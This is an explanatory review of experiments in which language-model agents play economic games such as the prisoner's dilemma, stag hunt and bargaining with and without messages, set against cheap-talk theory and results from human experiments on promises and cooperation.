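# Free-form communication between AI agents in economic games: effects on cooperation, efficiency, honesty and fairness

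## What is being compared when AI agents are allowed to talk?

Economic games are small formal models of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, such as two firms setting prices, neighbours deciding whether to pay for a shared road, or a buyer and a seller haggling. Economists have used these games for decades to study people in the laboratory, and researchers now put AI agents into them. The agents run on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have begun to let such agents negotiate, buy and coordinate for their users.

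The basic experiment runs the same game many times with messages between the players and many times without. It then compares how often the agents cooperate, how much value they create, who ends up with it, and whether what they wrote was true. Studies differ in what they mean by "with messages", and even more in what they mean by "without".

### One round, from the agent's side

A language-model agent is a model given a prompt, which is text from the experimenter that states the agent's role, the rules of the game and the record of play so far. The model replies with more text, and an ordinary program extracts the agent's move from it.

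*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a collection of two-player games for language models, includes one complete exchange. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have ten rounds to divide $1,000, and both get nothing if they never agree. Each round of delay reduces the value of Bob's money by 10 percent but doesn't affect Alice's. Alice's model was given these rules and asked for an offer in a fixed format with three fields: Alice's share, Bob's share and a message. It offered $900 for Alice and $100 for Bob, with the message "Let's start fair. I'll take the bigger share, but you get something too." Bob's model received all three fields and replied "reject". It then proposed $500 each, with a remark about fairness, and Alice's model accepted. By then Bob's $500 was worth $450, so the delay had reduced the total value from $1,000 to $950. In the version without messages, offers contain only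 the two shares.

In other games both players move at once. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran such games for ten rounds. In a silent round, each agent reads what both players did last time and how many points it earned, then answers with one letter, A or B. In the version with messages, each agent writes one short sentence before choosing. Once both have finished writing, the program shows each agent the other's sentence, and each chooses its letter. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so a difference in results should measure the effect of the messages.

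The comparison measures the effect of the message channel together with a few extra instructions. Only agents in the message condition read that messages are not binding, that they should judge incoming messages critically, and that both sides will use messages to raise their own scores.

Studies also differ in when agents communicate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), each agent chooses its move and then writes a sentence about it, which the opponent reads before the next round. The message can excuse the last move or promise the next one, but it cannot influence moves in the current round. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent makes a private plan, then a public announcement, and then acts. The agents announce in a fixed order, so later speakers know what earlier ones announced.

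All of these designs prompt the agents to write something. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) instead lets the agents choose whether to write. They know that a message board exists but are not told to use it, and they pursue their own tasks. The comparison group has no board. Allowing agents to talk is a different treatment from telling them to talk, and most of the literature tests something close to the latter.

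### The games

Two of the games use the same four numbers in a different order. Lorè and colleagues give these payoffs, with the agent's own points first and the other player's second:

| You | The other player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| defect | cooperate | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| cooperate | defect | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| defect | defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

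In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, you get 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting.

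Efficiency is a separate measure of how much of the available value the players obtain between them. Mutual cooperation yields 6 points in total, one-sided defection 5, and mutual defection 2, so the equilibrium, mutual defection, captures a third of the available value. Efficiency does not measure how evenly the players share the points. The 5–0 outcome is nearly as efficient as 3–3 but is the most unequal outcome possible in the game.

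Most of the AI experiments repeat the game, which can make cooperation an equilibrium. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell their agents that after every round there is a 70 percent chance of another. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …), or 10 points on average. Defecting now brings 5 points once and then 1 point in each later round, or about 7.3 on average. This calculation ignores the fact that the experimenters also flip a tenth of all moves at random. In *CoopEval*, a test of devices for sustaining cooperation, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is high enough, though permanent defection remains one too.

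In the stag hunt, cooperating means joining a hunt that succeeds only if the other player joins too. If you expect the other player to cooperate, you do better by cooperating, which earns 5, than by defecting, which earns 3. If you expect them to defect, you do better by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, though mutual cooperation is far better. Players fail to reach it because they doubt each other, not because they are tempted to defect.

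The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, give five agents 20 tokens each. Every agent decides how many to put into a common pool, the experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6, and all five share it equally. An agent that contributes c tokens therefore earns

(20 − c) + 1.6 × (all contributions) ÷ 5.

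A player gets back only 0.32 of each token they contribute, so each player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Yet all five finish with 32 tokens each if everyone gives everything, compared with 20 if nobody gives. If four players give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider gets 45.6 and the others get 25.6 each. Games with this structure, including the prisoner's dilemma, are called social dilemmas because each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Tirapongprasert and colleagues use a game that fits this structure more loosely, in which four agents choose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution that would otherwise ruin the crop.

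The remaining three games come from GLEE, in which players take turns. In the first, two players split a sum by alternating offers, as Alice and Bob do with their $1,000. The money loses value as they bargain, which puts pressure on them to agree.

When haggling over a price, the players also alternate offers, but they value the object differently. If it is worth $8,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer, a sale creates $4,000 of value, and the price determines only how they split it. In some configurations the object is worth more to the seller, so the efficient outcome is no sale. The experimenters also vary whether each side knows the other's valuation.

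In the persuasion game, the price is fixed, and the seller knows whether the product is good or bad but the buyer does not. The seller sends a message before the buyer decides whether to buy. In one configuration, the price is $100, a third of the products are good and worth $120 to the buyer, and the rest are worth nothing. The average product is worth $40, so a buyer with no further information should never buy. The seller profits from every sale, even of a bad product. This repeats for 20 rounds with a new product each time, so a seller can build or ruin a reputation. Messages in this game can be plainly true or false because they can be compared with the product's actual quality.

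### Promises and contracts

Nearly all the messages in these experiments are cheap talk: they cost nothing, bind nobody and leave every payoff where it was. An agent that promises to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma still earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. For this reason Tewolde and colleagues leave cheap talk off their list of mechanisms that can resolve a social dilemma. (Where a game has several equilibria, as in the stag hunt, theory gives words more room.)

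Unlike talk, an enforceable contract changes the payoffs. Suppose the two players accept a rule that a lone defector must pay the other player 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector brings 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting back, so cooperation is now the dominant choice. Tewolde and colleagues let their agents propose such contracts, vote on them and play under the winning one. In another condition, the agents can hand their move to a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan based on how many players have delegated to it. Agents may well use language to draft such agreements, but the agreements work because they are enforced, so results obtained with contracts are not evidence about talk.

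### Silence, menus and free text

Experiments also differ in how much agents can say. The most restrictive condition is silence, followed by structured messages, which agents choose from a fixed menu. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each message only announces an action, and the experimenters go through every possible combination of announcements in six one-shot games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) allows each agent one word in a four-player stag hunt, a format somewhere between a menu and free text.

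In free-form communication, agents choose what their messages say, though few studies leave the content entirely open. Lorè and colleagues give their agents one sentence of roughly 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and instruct them not to disclose the action they intend to take. A longer message is therefore not always more informative, since a single word can name a move and these agents are told not to reveal theirs. Who can read a message also matters. Seyedin and colleagues compare silence with public messages, private messages to one recipient, and both kinds of message together.

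The greater difficulty lies in what the free text replaces.

| Study | Models | Game | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorè and colleagues | four small models (7–9 billion parameters) | prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and two others | silence | one short sentence before acting |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | prisoner's dilemma, harvesting and cleaning | silence | one sentence, read in the next round |
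| Seyedin and colleagues | six, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | public goods | silence | public messages, private messages or both |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | four, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 | stag hunt | silence | one word |
| Shapira and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 and 2025 | splitting a sum, haggling | bare offers | offers with free text |
| Shapira and colleagues | the same 13 | persuasion | a two-valued message | free text |

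The first four rows compare games with messages to games with no communication. In the last two rows, the players communicate in both conditions, because even a bare offer of $100 out of $1,000 reveals a good deal about what the player making it wants. The text adds argument and tone.

The persuasion game is the extreme case. The only thing the seller knows that the buyer does not is whether the product is good or bad, and a one-bit message, with two possible values, is enough to reveal it. Free text can add description, flattery, reasons, and reminders of past honesty, but no more information about quality. If buyers do worse with free text than with the one-bit message, then prose is worse than a plain signal. This does not establish that talk is worse than silence, because GLEE has no persuasion game without messages.

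Comparing agents that exchange messages with silent ones cannot show whether free-form text is needed. If the agents with messages do better, a bare "yes" might have worked as well as a full sentence, and only a third condition with a structured message could separate the two explanations. Lorè and colleagues tested instead whether the meaning of the text matters at all. They took decisions from finished games, replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences about the colour of the sky and the number of sides of a square, and measured how the model's choice shifted.

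### Two meanings of "learning"

An agent often plays differently in round ten than in round one, but in most of these experiments only the prompt has changed, not the model. By round ten the prompt contains nine rounds of moves, payoffs and perhaps messages, and the model responds to them. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, every agent also scores its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5 after each round, and the scores go into the next round's prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou have a second model, Claude Opus 4.1, write strategic lessons from earlier games, which they add to the prompts for later ones. Without the added text, the agent would play as it did at the start. Shi and colleagues warn that even a steady trend over ten rounds could come from rules of thumb that depend on the prompt's wording, rather than from strategic learning.

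The other kind of learning is training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed during play. If researchers train a model on the points it earns, it carries the resulting habits into its next game, even with an empty history. Every model has already been trained extensively before the experiment begins, and a small part of its training text discusses these games. Tewolde and colleagues leave the games' names and familiar strategy labels out of their prompts to encourage genuine reasoning, and Lorè and colleagues also show their agents the payoffs without the game's usual name.

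A third procedure, simulated evolution, can look like training. Tewolde and colleagues and Tirapongprasert and colleagues both use the average payoffs from finished games to calculate which types of agent would spread through a population if the more successful ones multiplied. This calculation changes the mix of agents but not the agents themselves. Most of the evidence on talk between AI agents comes from fixed models reading a growing history, and only a small part comes from models whose weights change with the payoffs.

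## What does game theory say that costless talk can achieve?

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory for economists, explain that cheap talk can matter even though it does not directly affect payoffs, because the listener may act on the message and that action does affect payoffs. They also reject the belief that players who can talk will reliably find an efficient outcome.

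Their first example is a job offer. A firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Sally, the applicant, knows whether her ability is high or low, while the firm thinks the two equally likely. If Sally wants only the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth, the firm believes her, and she gets the right job. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she claims high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing. It then gives her the undemanding job, the better choice at even odds, which wastes her talent if her ability is high. The same claim is therefore informative only when Sally's interests agree with the firm's.

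### How much a biased sender can reveal

Often the two sides' interests agree only in part. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it without knowing it. In the standard case, the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. They proved that the sender then reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected an error in the proof; the theorem stands.)

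Wolitzky (2024) sets out the usual example in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. The truth t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks an action a and loses (t − a)², and so wants the action to match the truth. The sender loses (t + b − a)², and so wants the action to exceed the truth by b, the bias.

Let the bias be 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the action it wanted. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.1, the sender would add 0.2. The receiver therefore cannot rely on exact reports, but the sender can still convey some information by being vague. Suppose the sender says "low" when the truth is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver does best to choose the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

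A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants the action to be 0.4. The two available actions, 0.15 and 0.65, are both 0.25 away from that, so this sender is indifferent between the two words. A sender who sees less than 0.3 prefers "low", and one who sees more prefers "high". At 0.2, the sender's ideal action is 0.3. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" would move the action to 0.65, which is further from its ideal than 0.15 is.

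With a bias of 0.1, an equilibrium can have at most two words. The indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Two intervals fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7, but three would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the whole range is only 1. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven intervals fit, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

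Even two words cut the average squared error to 0.031, from 0.083 without them, when the receiver always chooses 0.5. The sender's average loss is this error plus b², which is 0.01, so the sender gains as much from the talk as the receiver. The temptation to exaggerate hurts the sender as well as the receiver, because the sender's loss would be only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth.

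This is the best of several equilibria. Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver is right to ignore everything the sender says. Theorists need a further assumption to rule it out. Wolitzky reports that Chen, Kartik and Sobel add a tiny chance that the sender simply reports the truth and a tiny chance that the receiver simply believes the report. If the sender also gives higher reports when the truth is higher, and the receiver takes higher actions when the report is higher, only the most informative equilibrium survives in this example.

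The seller in GLEE's persuasion game has a more extreme bias, since it profits from every sale. In a single sale, every seller would send whichever message persuaded the buyer, so no message can be informative. But a comparison between products can be. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and a buyer wants at most one. The seller doesn't care which one it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If the buyer's value for each product, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an honest comparison benefits both sides and raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

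### When to believe a promise

In social dilemmas, agents talk mostly about what they are going to do. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such messages. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together and don't mind where. A speaker who expects the friend to follow will want to go there, and a speaker who is going elsewhere would not want to send the friend to the wrong place.

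The promise "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. It is not self-committing because, with the payoffs given earlier, a speaker whose partner believes the promise and cooperates gets 5 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. It is not self-signalling because a speaker who intends to defect also wants the partner to cooperate, and gets 5 points instead of 1 if the partner does. If the game is played once and the players care only about their points, talk should not affect their choices.

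The stag hunt is a harder case. If you promise to cooperate and your partner believes you and cooperates, you get 5 by keeping your word and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But you would make the same promise if you intended to play safe and defect, because defecting gets you 3 if your partner cooperates and 1 otherwise.

Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes him as saying that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin concede that the argument has force, but they "suspect" that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They don't prove this, and the payoffs alone can't settle whether it is true.

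The payoffs determine how much reassurance talk would have to supply. If you think your partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns you 5p on average and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better once p exceeds 1/3. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two stag hunters get 9 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, a lone rabbit hunter gets 8 and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. Hunting stag is then better only if p exceeds 7/8. Aumann's objection applies equally to both games, but a message that persuades you only a little could be enough to make you cooperate in the first game and not in the second. Results from one stag hunt may therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

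An experimenter could also isolate Aumann's objection. It applies when players have a strict preference about what the other does, and *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, an experiment with people, found agreements fragile under that condition. Suppose a defector in the stag hunt got 5/3 points whatever the partner did, with the other payoffs unchanged. You would still cooperate only if p exceeded 1/3, so the risk would be the same, but a player who meant to defect would no longer gain by misleading the partner. If talk raised cooperation much more in this version than in the original, Aumann's reasoning would explain the difference.

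### Talk in repeated games

Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt. Take the two plans compared earlier, with the same 70 percent chance of another round. These are the average total points for the player choosing the row:

| Your plan | Partner cooperates until someone defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until someone defects | 10 | 2.3 |
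| Always defect | 7.3 | 3.3 |

The four payoffs are now ordered as in the stag hunt. Each plan is the best reply to itself, so both are equilibria, and a player should choose conditional cooperation if the partner is more than about 27 percent likely to do the same. Unlike in the one-shot game, talk can help the players settle on the better equilibrium.

Aumann's objection still applies here. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two firms proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is self-committing if both firms then punish cheating, but a firm that plans to cheat would make it too. In the table, a player who always defects gets 7.3 points if the partner accepts the proposal and 3.3 if not. Farrell and Rabin note that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. No punishment can do this in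 the prisoner's dilemma, because any player can guarantee the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point per round by defecting. Farrell and Rabin nonetheless think it unwise to assume that such talk is harmless, and point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices.

Players can also use talk to explain accidental moves. Tirapongprasert and colleagues flip a tenth of all moves at random, so in any round there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of two players' moves is flipped. Under a rule of permanent punishment, one accidental defection ends cooperation. A player could write "that was a mistake", but a deliberate defector would write the same thing, and a partner who always accepted the excuse would be exploited every round.

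An excuse can work if the offender accepts a penalty. Suppose that after a defection the offender must cooperate for one round while the partner defects, and then both return to cooperating. With a 70 percent chance of another round, deliberate defection brings 5 points now and 0 in the penalty round. Cooperating brings 3 now and, on average, 2.1 in the next round. Defection therefore earns slightly less, 5 points against 5.1, if we ignore further errors. The offender also does better by accepting the penalty, which is worth 7 points on average, than by defecting again and postponing it, which is worth 5.9. Talk lets the players agree on which of many possible repair rules to follow and on which player must take the penalty, but it does not prove that the first defection was an accident.

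Talk is less useful for coordinating when players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend an evening together. Each gets 2 points for being together at their own favourite event, 1 for being together at the other's, and 0 for being apart. If one announces the opera and the other the prize fight, they still don't know where to meet. More rounds of talk help. Farrell and Rabin cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what they would get by letting the other choose, which here is 1 point.

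### Bargaining

In the simplest bargaining model there is nothing for talk to do. Ariel Rubinstein analysed two players who alternate offers over a sum of money, with no final round, when each knows how costly delay is to the other. Let money lose 10 percent of its value to both players with every round of delay, and let x be the share that the player making an offer can secure. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one and secures x then, which is worth 0.9x now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and keeps the rest:

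x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526.

In the game's only equilibrium, the first mover offers 47.4 percent and keeps 52.6 percent, and the other player accepts at once. Because there is no other equilibrium and neither side has private information to reveal, a message attached to the offer should not matter. Real bargaining is slower. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that only about 17 percent of bargaining exchanges ended in agreement right after the buyer's first offer.

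The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob, whose $1,000 loses value only for Bob but who have just ten rounds. Bob makes the tenth offer and could then demand everything. In round nine, Alice must therefore offer him $900, which is what $1,000 a round later is worth to him, and she keeps $100. In round eight, Bob need only offer Alice the $100 she could get by waiting. Continuing back to the first round, Alice should offer Bob about $590 and keep $410, even though waiting costs her nothing, because making the last offer helps Bob more than patience helps her. The two models settled on $500 each in round two, where Bob could have kept $656. His remark about fairness may have contributed, but this theory gives no weight to the remark or to fairness itself.

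Private information makes bargaining harder. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller and a buyer bargaining over one object, each knowing only their own valuation. They proved that if the possible valuations spread continuously over overlapping ranges, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale, as long as nobody subsidises the deal and either side may walk away. Talking can't remove this limit, because the proof covers every equilibrium of every procedure, including procedures with unlimited talk.

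They also calculated the best possible result when each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The object is sold only if it is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. This rule captures about 84 percent of the possible gains from trade but misses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, the ones that would have created the least value. The two sides can achieve this result by each naming a price in secret and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its valuation plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its valuation plus 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer bids about 0.48, and they miss a sale that would have created 0.2 in value.

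The theorem depends on those continuous ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree then achieves every worthwhile sale. An experiment that draws valuations from a short list may therefore have no unavoidable loss, and full efficiency in it would not mean that talk had achieved something the theorem rules out.

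Talk can still change which bargains happen. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), the buyer and seller can each say whether they are keen to trade before they name their prices. Sounding keen brings a worse price but makes negotiations more likely to go ahead, and this trade-off can keep people honest. Suppose a buyer who sounds keen has a 90 percent chance of buying at $50, and one who sounds reluctant has a 50 percent chance of buying at $40. A buyer who values the object at $100 expects to gain $45 by sounding keen and $30 by sounding reluctant. A buyer who values it at $55 expects to gain $4.50 by sounding keen and $7.50 by sounding reluctant. Sounding keen is the better choice only for buyers who value the object at more than $62.50.

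Such talk need not increase the total gains. When valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the procedure without talk already has an equilibrium that reaches the 84 percent limit. It also has others, including one in which both sides name prices so extreme that they never trade, and talk can influence which equilibrium the players reach.

Online sellers seem to face the same choice between price and speed. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they would take less for a quick sale.

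What talk can achieve depends heavily on what follows it. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, studied a seller who posts a take-it-or-leave-it price after any number of rounds of conversation. They proved that with a single good, talk cannot improve either side's expected result. In their example, the buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, and the seller would charge $50 without talk. The buyer could propose a code that separates the $50 buyers from the rest, and both sides would gain on average if buyers used it honestly. But a $50 buyer who posed as one of the others would get the good for $10 whenever the seller's cost was low, for an expected gain of $24 instead of nothing. The seller foresees this and ignores the code.

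The result changes in a slightly richer market. In another of their examples, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, and the buyer speaks before learning its colour. Half the buyers insist on their favourite colour and would pay $40 for it. The other half would pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. If buyers say which colour they prefer, the dealer charges $40 when the car is that colour and $46 when it isn't, and no buyer gains by lying. Talking raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from 50 cents to $2.

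Talk can also shift money from one party to the other without increasing their combined gain. In a third example, with two goods, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser let the seller ask which good the buyer values more before setting prices. Her expected profit rises from $335 to $339, and the buyer's gain falls from $15 to $11. He cannot protect himself by staying silent, because she can announce in advance how she will interpret silence.

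### Predictions, game by game

These predictions assume that players care only about their own payoffs and reason correctly about each other. People often depart from them, and an agent that dislikes breaking its word is in effect playing a game with different payoffs from the stated ones.

| Game | Predicted effect of talk |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, played once | None. Players promise to cooperate and then defect. |
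| The same games, repeated, with a known last round | None. Everyone defects in the last round, so there is nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. |
| The same games, repeated, with no known end | Talk may help players settle on cooperation, provided the chance of another round is at least 50 percent in the prisoner's dilemma or 53 percent in the public goods game. |
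| Stag hunt | Disputed: none according to Aumann, more cooperation according to Farrell and Rabin. |
| Splitting a sum, with the costs of delay known | None. The first offer succeeds, with or without text. |
| Haggling with private valuations | Talk may change who trades and at what price, but it cannot secure every worthwhile sale when valuations spread over overlapping ranges. |
| Persuasion, single sale | None. Buyers ignore claims about quality. |

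In most of these games, writing sentences instead of choosing from a menu should make no difference. Wolitzky shows that a menu with one message for each way the receiver might respond, including responding at random, can reproduce any equilibrium that a richer language allows. For example, a seller needs very few messages when the buyer can only accept or refuse.

Farrell and Rabin describe one case where a fixed menu of messages could do better than free text. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and the firm can hire her for either task or as a manager who chooses the task herself. If she can only say "task one" or "task two", there is an equilibrium in which she tells the truth and the firm hires her for the right task. She gets 2 and the firm gets 5. In ordinary English, she can also say that she won't tell until she is manager. Farrell and Rabin argue that the firm would understand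 her and hire her as manager, and then each side gets 3. Free text lets the informed party decline to answer, which in this game raises Sally's payoff and lowers the total from 7 to 6.

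## How much does talk help people in the same games?

People cooperate far more in a social dilemma when they can talk first, even if they play only once and talk should in theory have no effect. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, compared 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments with a model of pure self-interest. The model's predictions were usually wrong, and they were least accurate about the effect of language.

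*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 estimates of how talk affects cooperation. It measured the effect in standard deviations, which are based on how much people's cooperation normally varies. Talk raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations overall, by 1.21 when people met face to face and by 0.46 when they wrote to each other. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who has talked face to face is more cooperative than 89 percent of people who haven't communicated. For written messages the figure is 68 percent. The effect was larger in bigger groups, and did not detectably differ between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

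*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a much larger review, compared nine features of the rules across six decades of prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments with more than 229,000 participants. Communication and sanctions, meaning rewards and punishments for what players do, raised cooperation the most.

Meeting and talking raises the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points on average, a figure that *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) takes from Sally and from earlier work by Balliet. People who meet exchange looks, tone of voice and small talk as well as sentences about the game. AI agents exchange only text, so it matters which of these produces the increase.

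### Seeing, talking and promising

In an experiment by He and colleagues, pairs of people in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once, with the parts of a conversation added one at a time. Two cooperators got 8 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 12 while the partner got nothing. Some pairs met only after they had chosen. Others sat together in silence for ten seconds before choosing. A third set talked for two minutes but could not say anything that cooperating or defecting would make a lie, which ruled out promises. The last set talked for two minutes about whatever they liked.

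| Before choosing | Players who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 21% | 4% |
| Ten seconds of silence | 24% | 8% |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% | 22% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 68% |

Each cooperator adds 4 to the pair's total, so free talk raised the average pair's earnings from about 61 percent to about 89 percent of the available value.

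The experiment tested three explanations for why talk helps. Meeting a partner may reduce social distance and make people less willing to cheat them. Talking may reveal whether a partner tends to cooperate. People may also feel bound by their promises. The silent meeting tested the first explanation, and the 3 points it added could easily be due to chance.

To separate type detection from reluctance to break a promise, He and colleagues asked every player how likely the partner was to cooperate. In the three conditions without promises, equally optimistic players cooperated at about the same rate. The researchers used this relationship to predict that the free talkers would have cooperated 62.4 percent of the time if the conversation had changed only their optimism. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. They attribute this gap, 26 percent of the total rise of 56 points, to reluctance to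 break a promise, and the other 74 percent to type detection.

Players detected cooperators mainly from what they said. After a silent meeting, players could not tell cooperators from defectors. After talk without promises, they rated partners who went on to cooperate as 16 points more likely to cooperate than partners who went on to defect. After free talk, the difference was 37 points. Of the 74 free talkers, 61 made a promise, and 54 of those cooperated, compared with three of the 13 who made no promise. A promise was useful evidence about the partner as well as a commitment. The 56 points break down roughly into 3 from the silent meeting, 19 from talk without promises, 19 from promises as evidence and 15 from promises as commitments.

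This breakdown assumes that optimism causes cooperation, but a player who had already decided to defect might have reported a low estimate as an excuse. The experimenters also didn't choose who made a promise, so cooperative people may make more of them. A trust experiment cited by He and colleagues supports this possibility, since people tended to keep promises even when they knew the other player had never received them.

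A silent ten-second meeting is also a weak test of social distance. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reports a public goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Some groups discussed an unrelated topic before they knew about the game, which raised their contributions. Groups that could discuss the game itself contributed even more. Both kinds of talk raised contributions mainly among people who were not already close, which suggests that conversation partly substitutes for friendship.

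The Namibian results fit type detection less well. Discussing the game changed what the villagers contributed but hardly changed what they expected their neighbours to contribute. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people felt obliged to do what they had said they would. Earlier laboratory studies mostly found little benefit from talk unrelated to the game. In one, by Dawes and colleagues, the cooperation rate was 35 percent after an unrelated discussion and 27 percent after none.

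### Why people keep their word

A promise to cooperate is good evidence only if people tend to keep such promises, and in a one-shot game they lose money by doing so. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied this with a trust game in *Promises and Partnership*. Player A can stay out, which gives each player $5. If A goes in, B chooses between keeping $14 and leaving A nothing, or taking $10 and rolling a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. A never learns whether B rolled. A selfish B would keep the $14 whatever B had written to A beforehand, so A should stay out.

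In one condition, B could first send A a free-form handwritten note. These notes raised the share of A players who went in from 56 to 74 percent, and the share of B players who rolled from 44 to 67 percent. The share of pairs in which both cooperated rose from 20 to 50 percent. When staying out paid $7 each, which made trust less attractive, that share rose from 8 to 31 percent. Notes from A to B, which could ask B to cooperate but couldn't promise that B would, had no clear effect, with 39 percent of B players rolling.

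Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the result to guilt. They argue that B dislikes disappointing A, and that A's disappointment is greater the more A expects. If B thinks A is 40 percent sure that B will roll, A expects $4 on average, so keeping the $14 disappoints A by $4. B also gains $4 by not rolling, so guilt will deter B only if B minds each dollar of A's disappointment as much as losing a dollar of their own. If a promise raises A's confidence to 80 percent, the disappointment is $8, and B needs to mind each dollar of it only half as much. A promise can therefore be credible because it raises expectations that B doesn't want to disappoint.

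Their data fit this account. After free-form notes, B players who rolled thought that A players put the chance of a roll at 73 percent on average, against 45 percent for those who kept the money. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who intends to roll may assume that others expect it.

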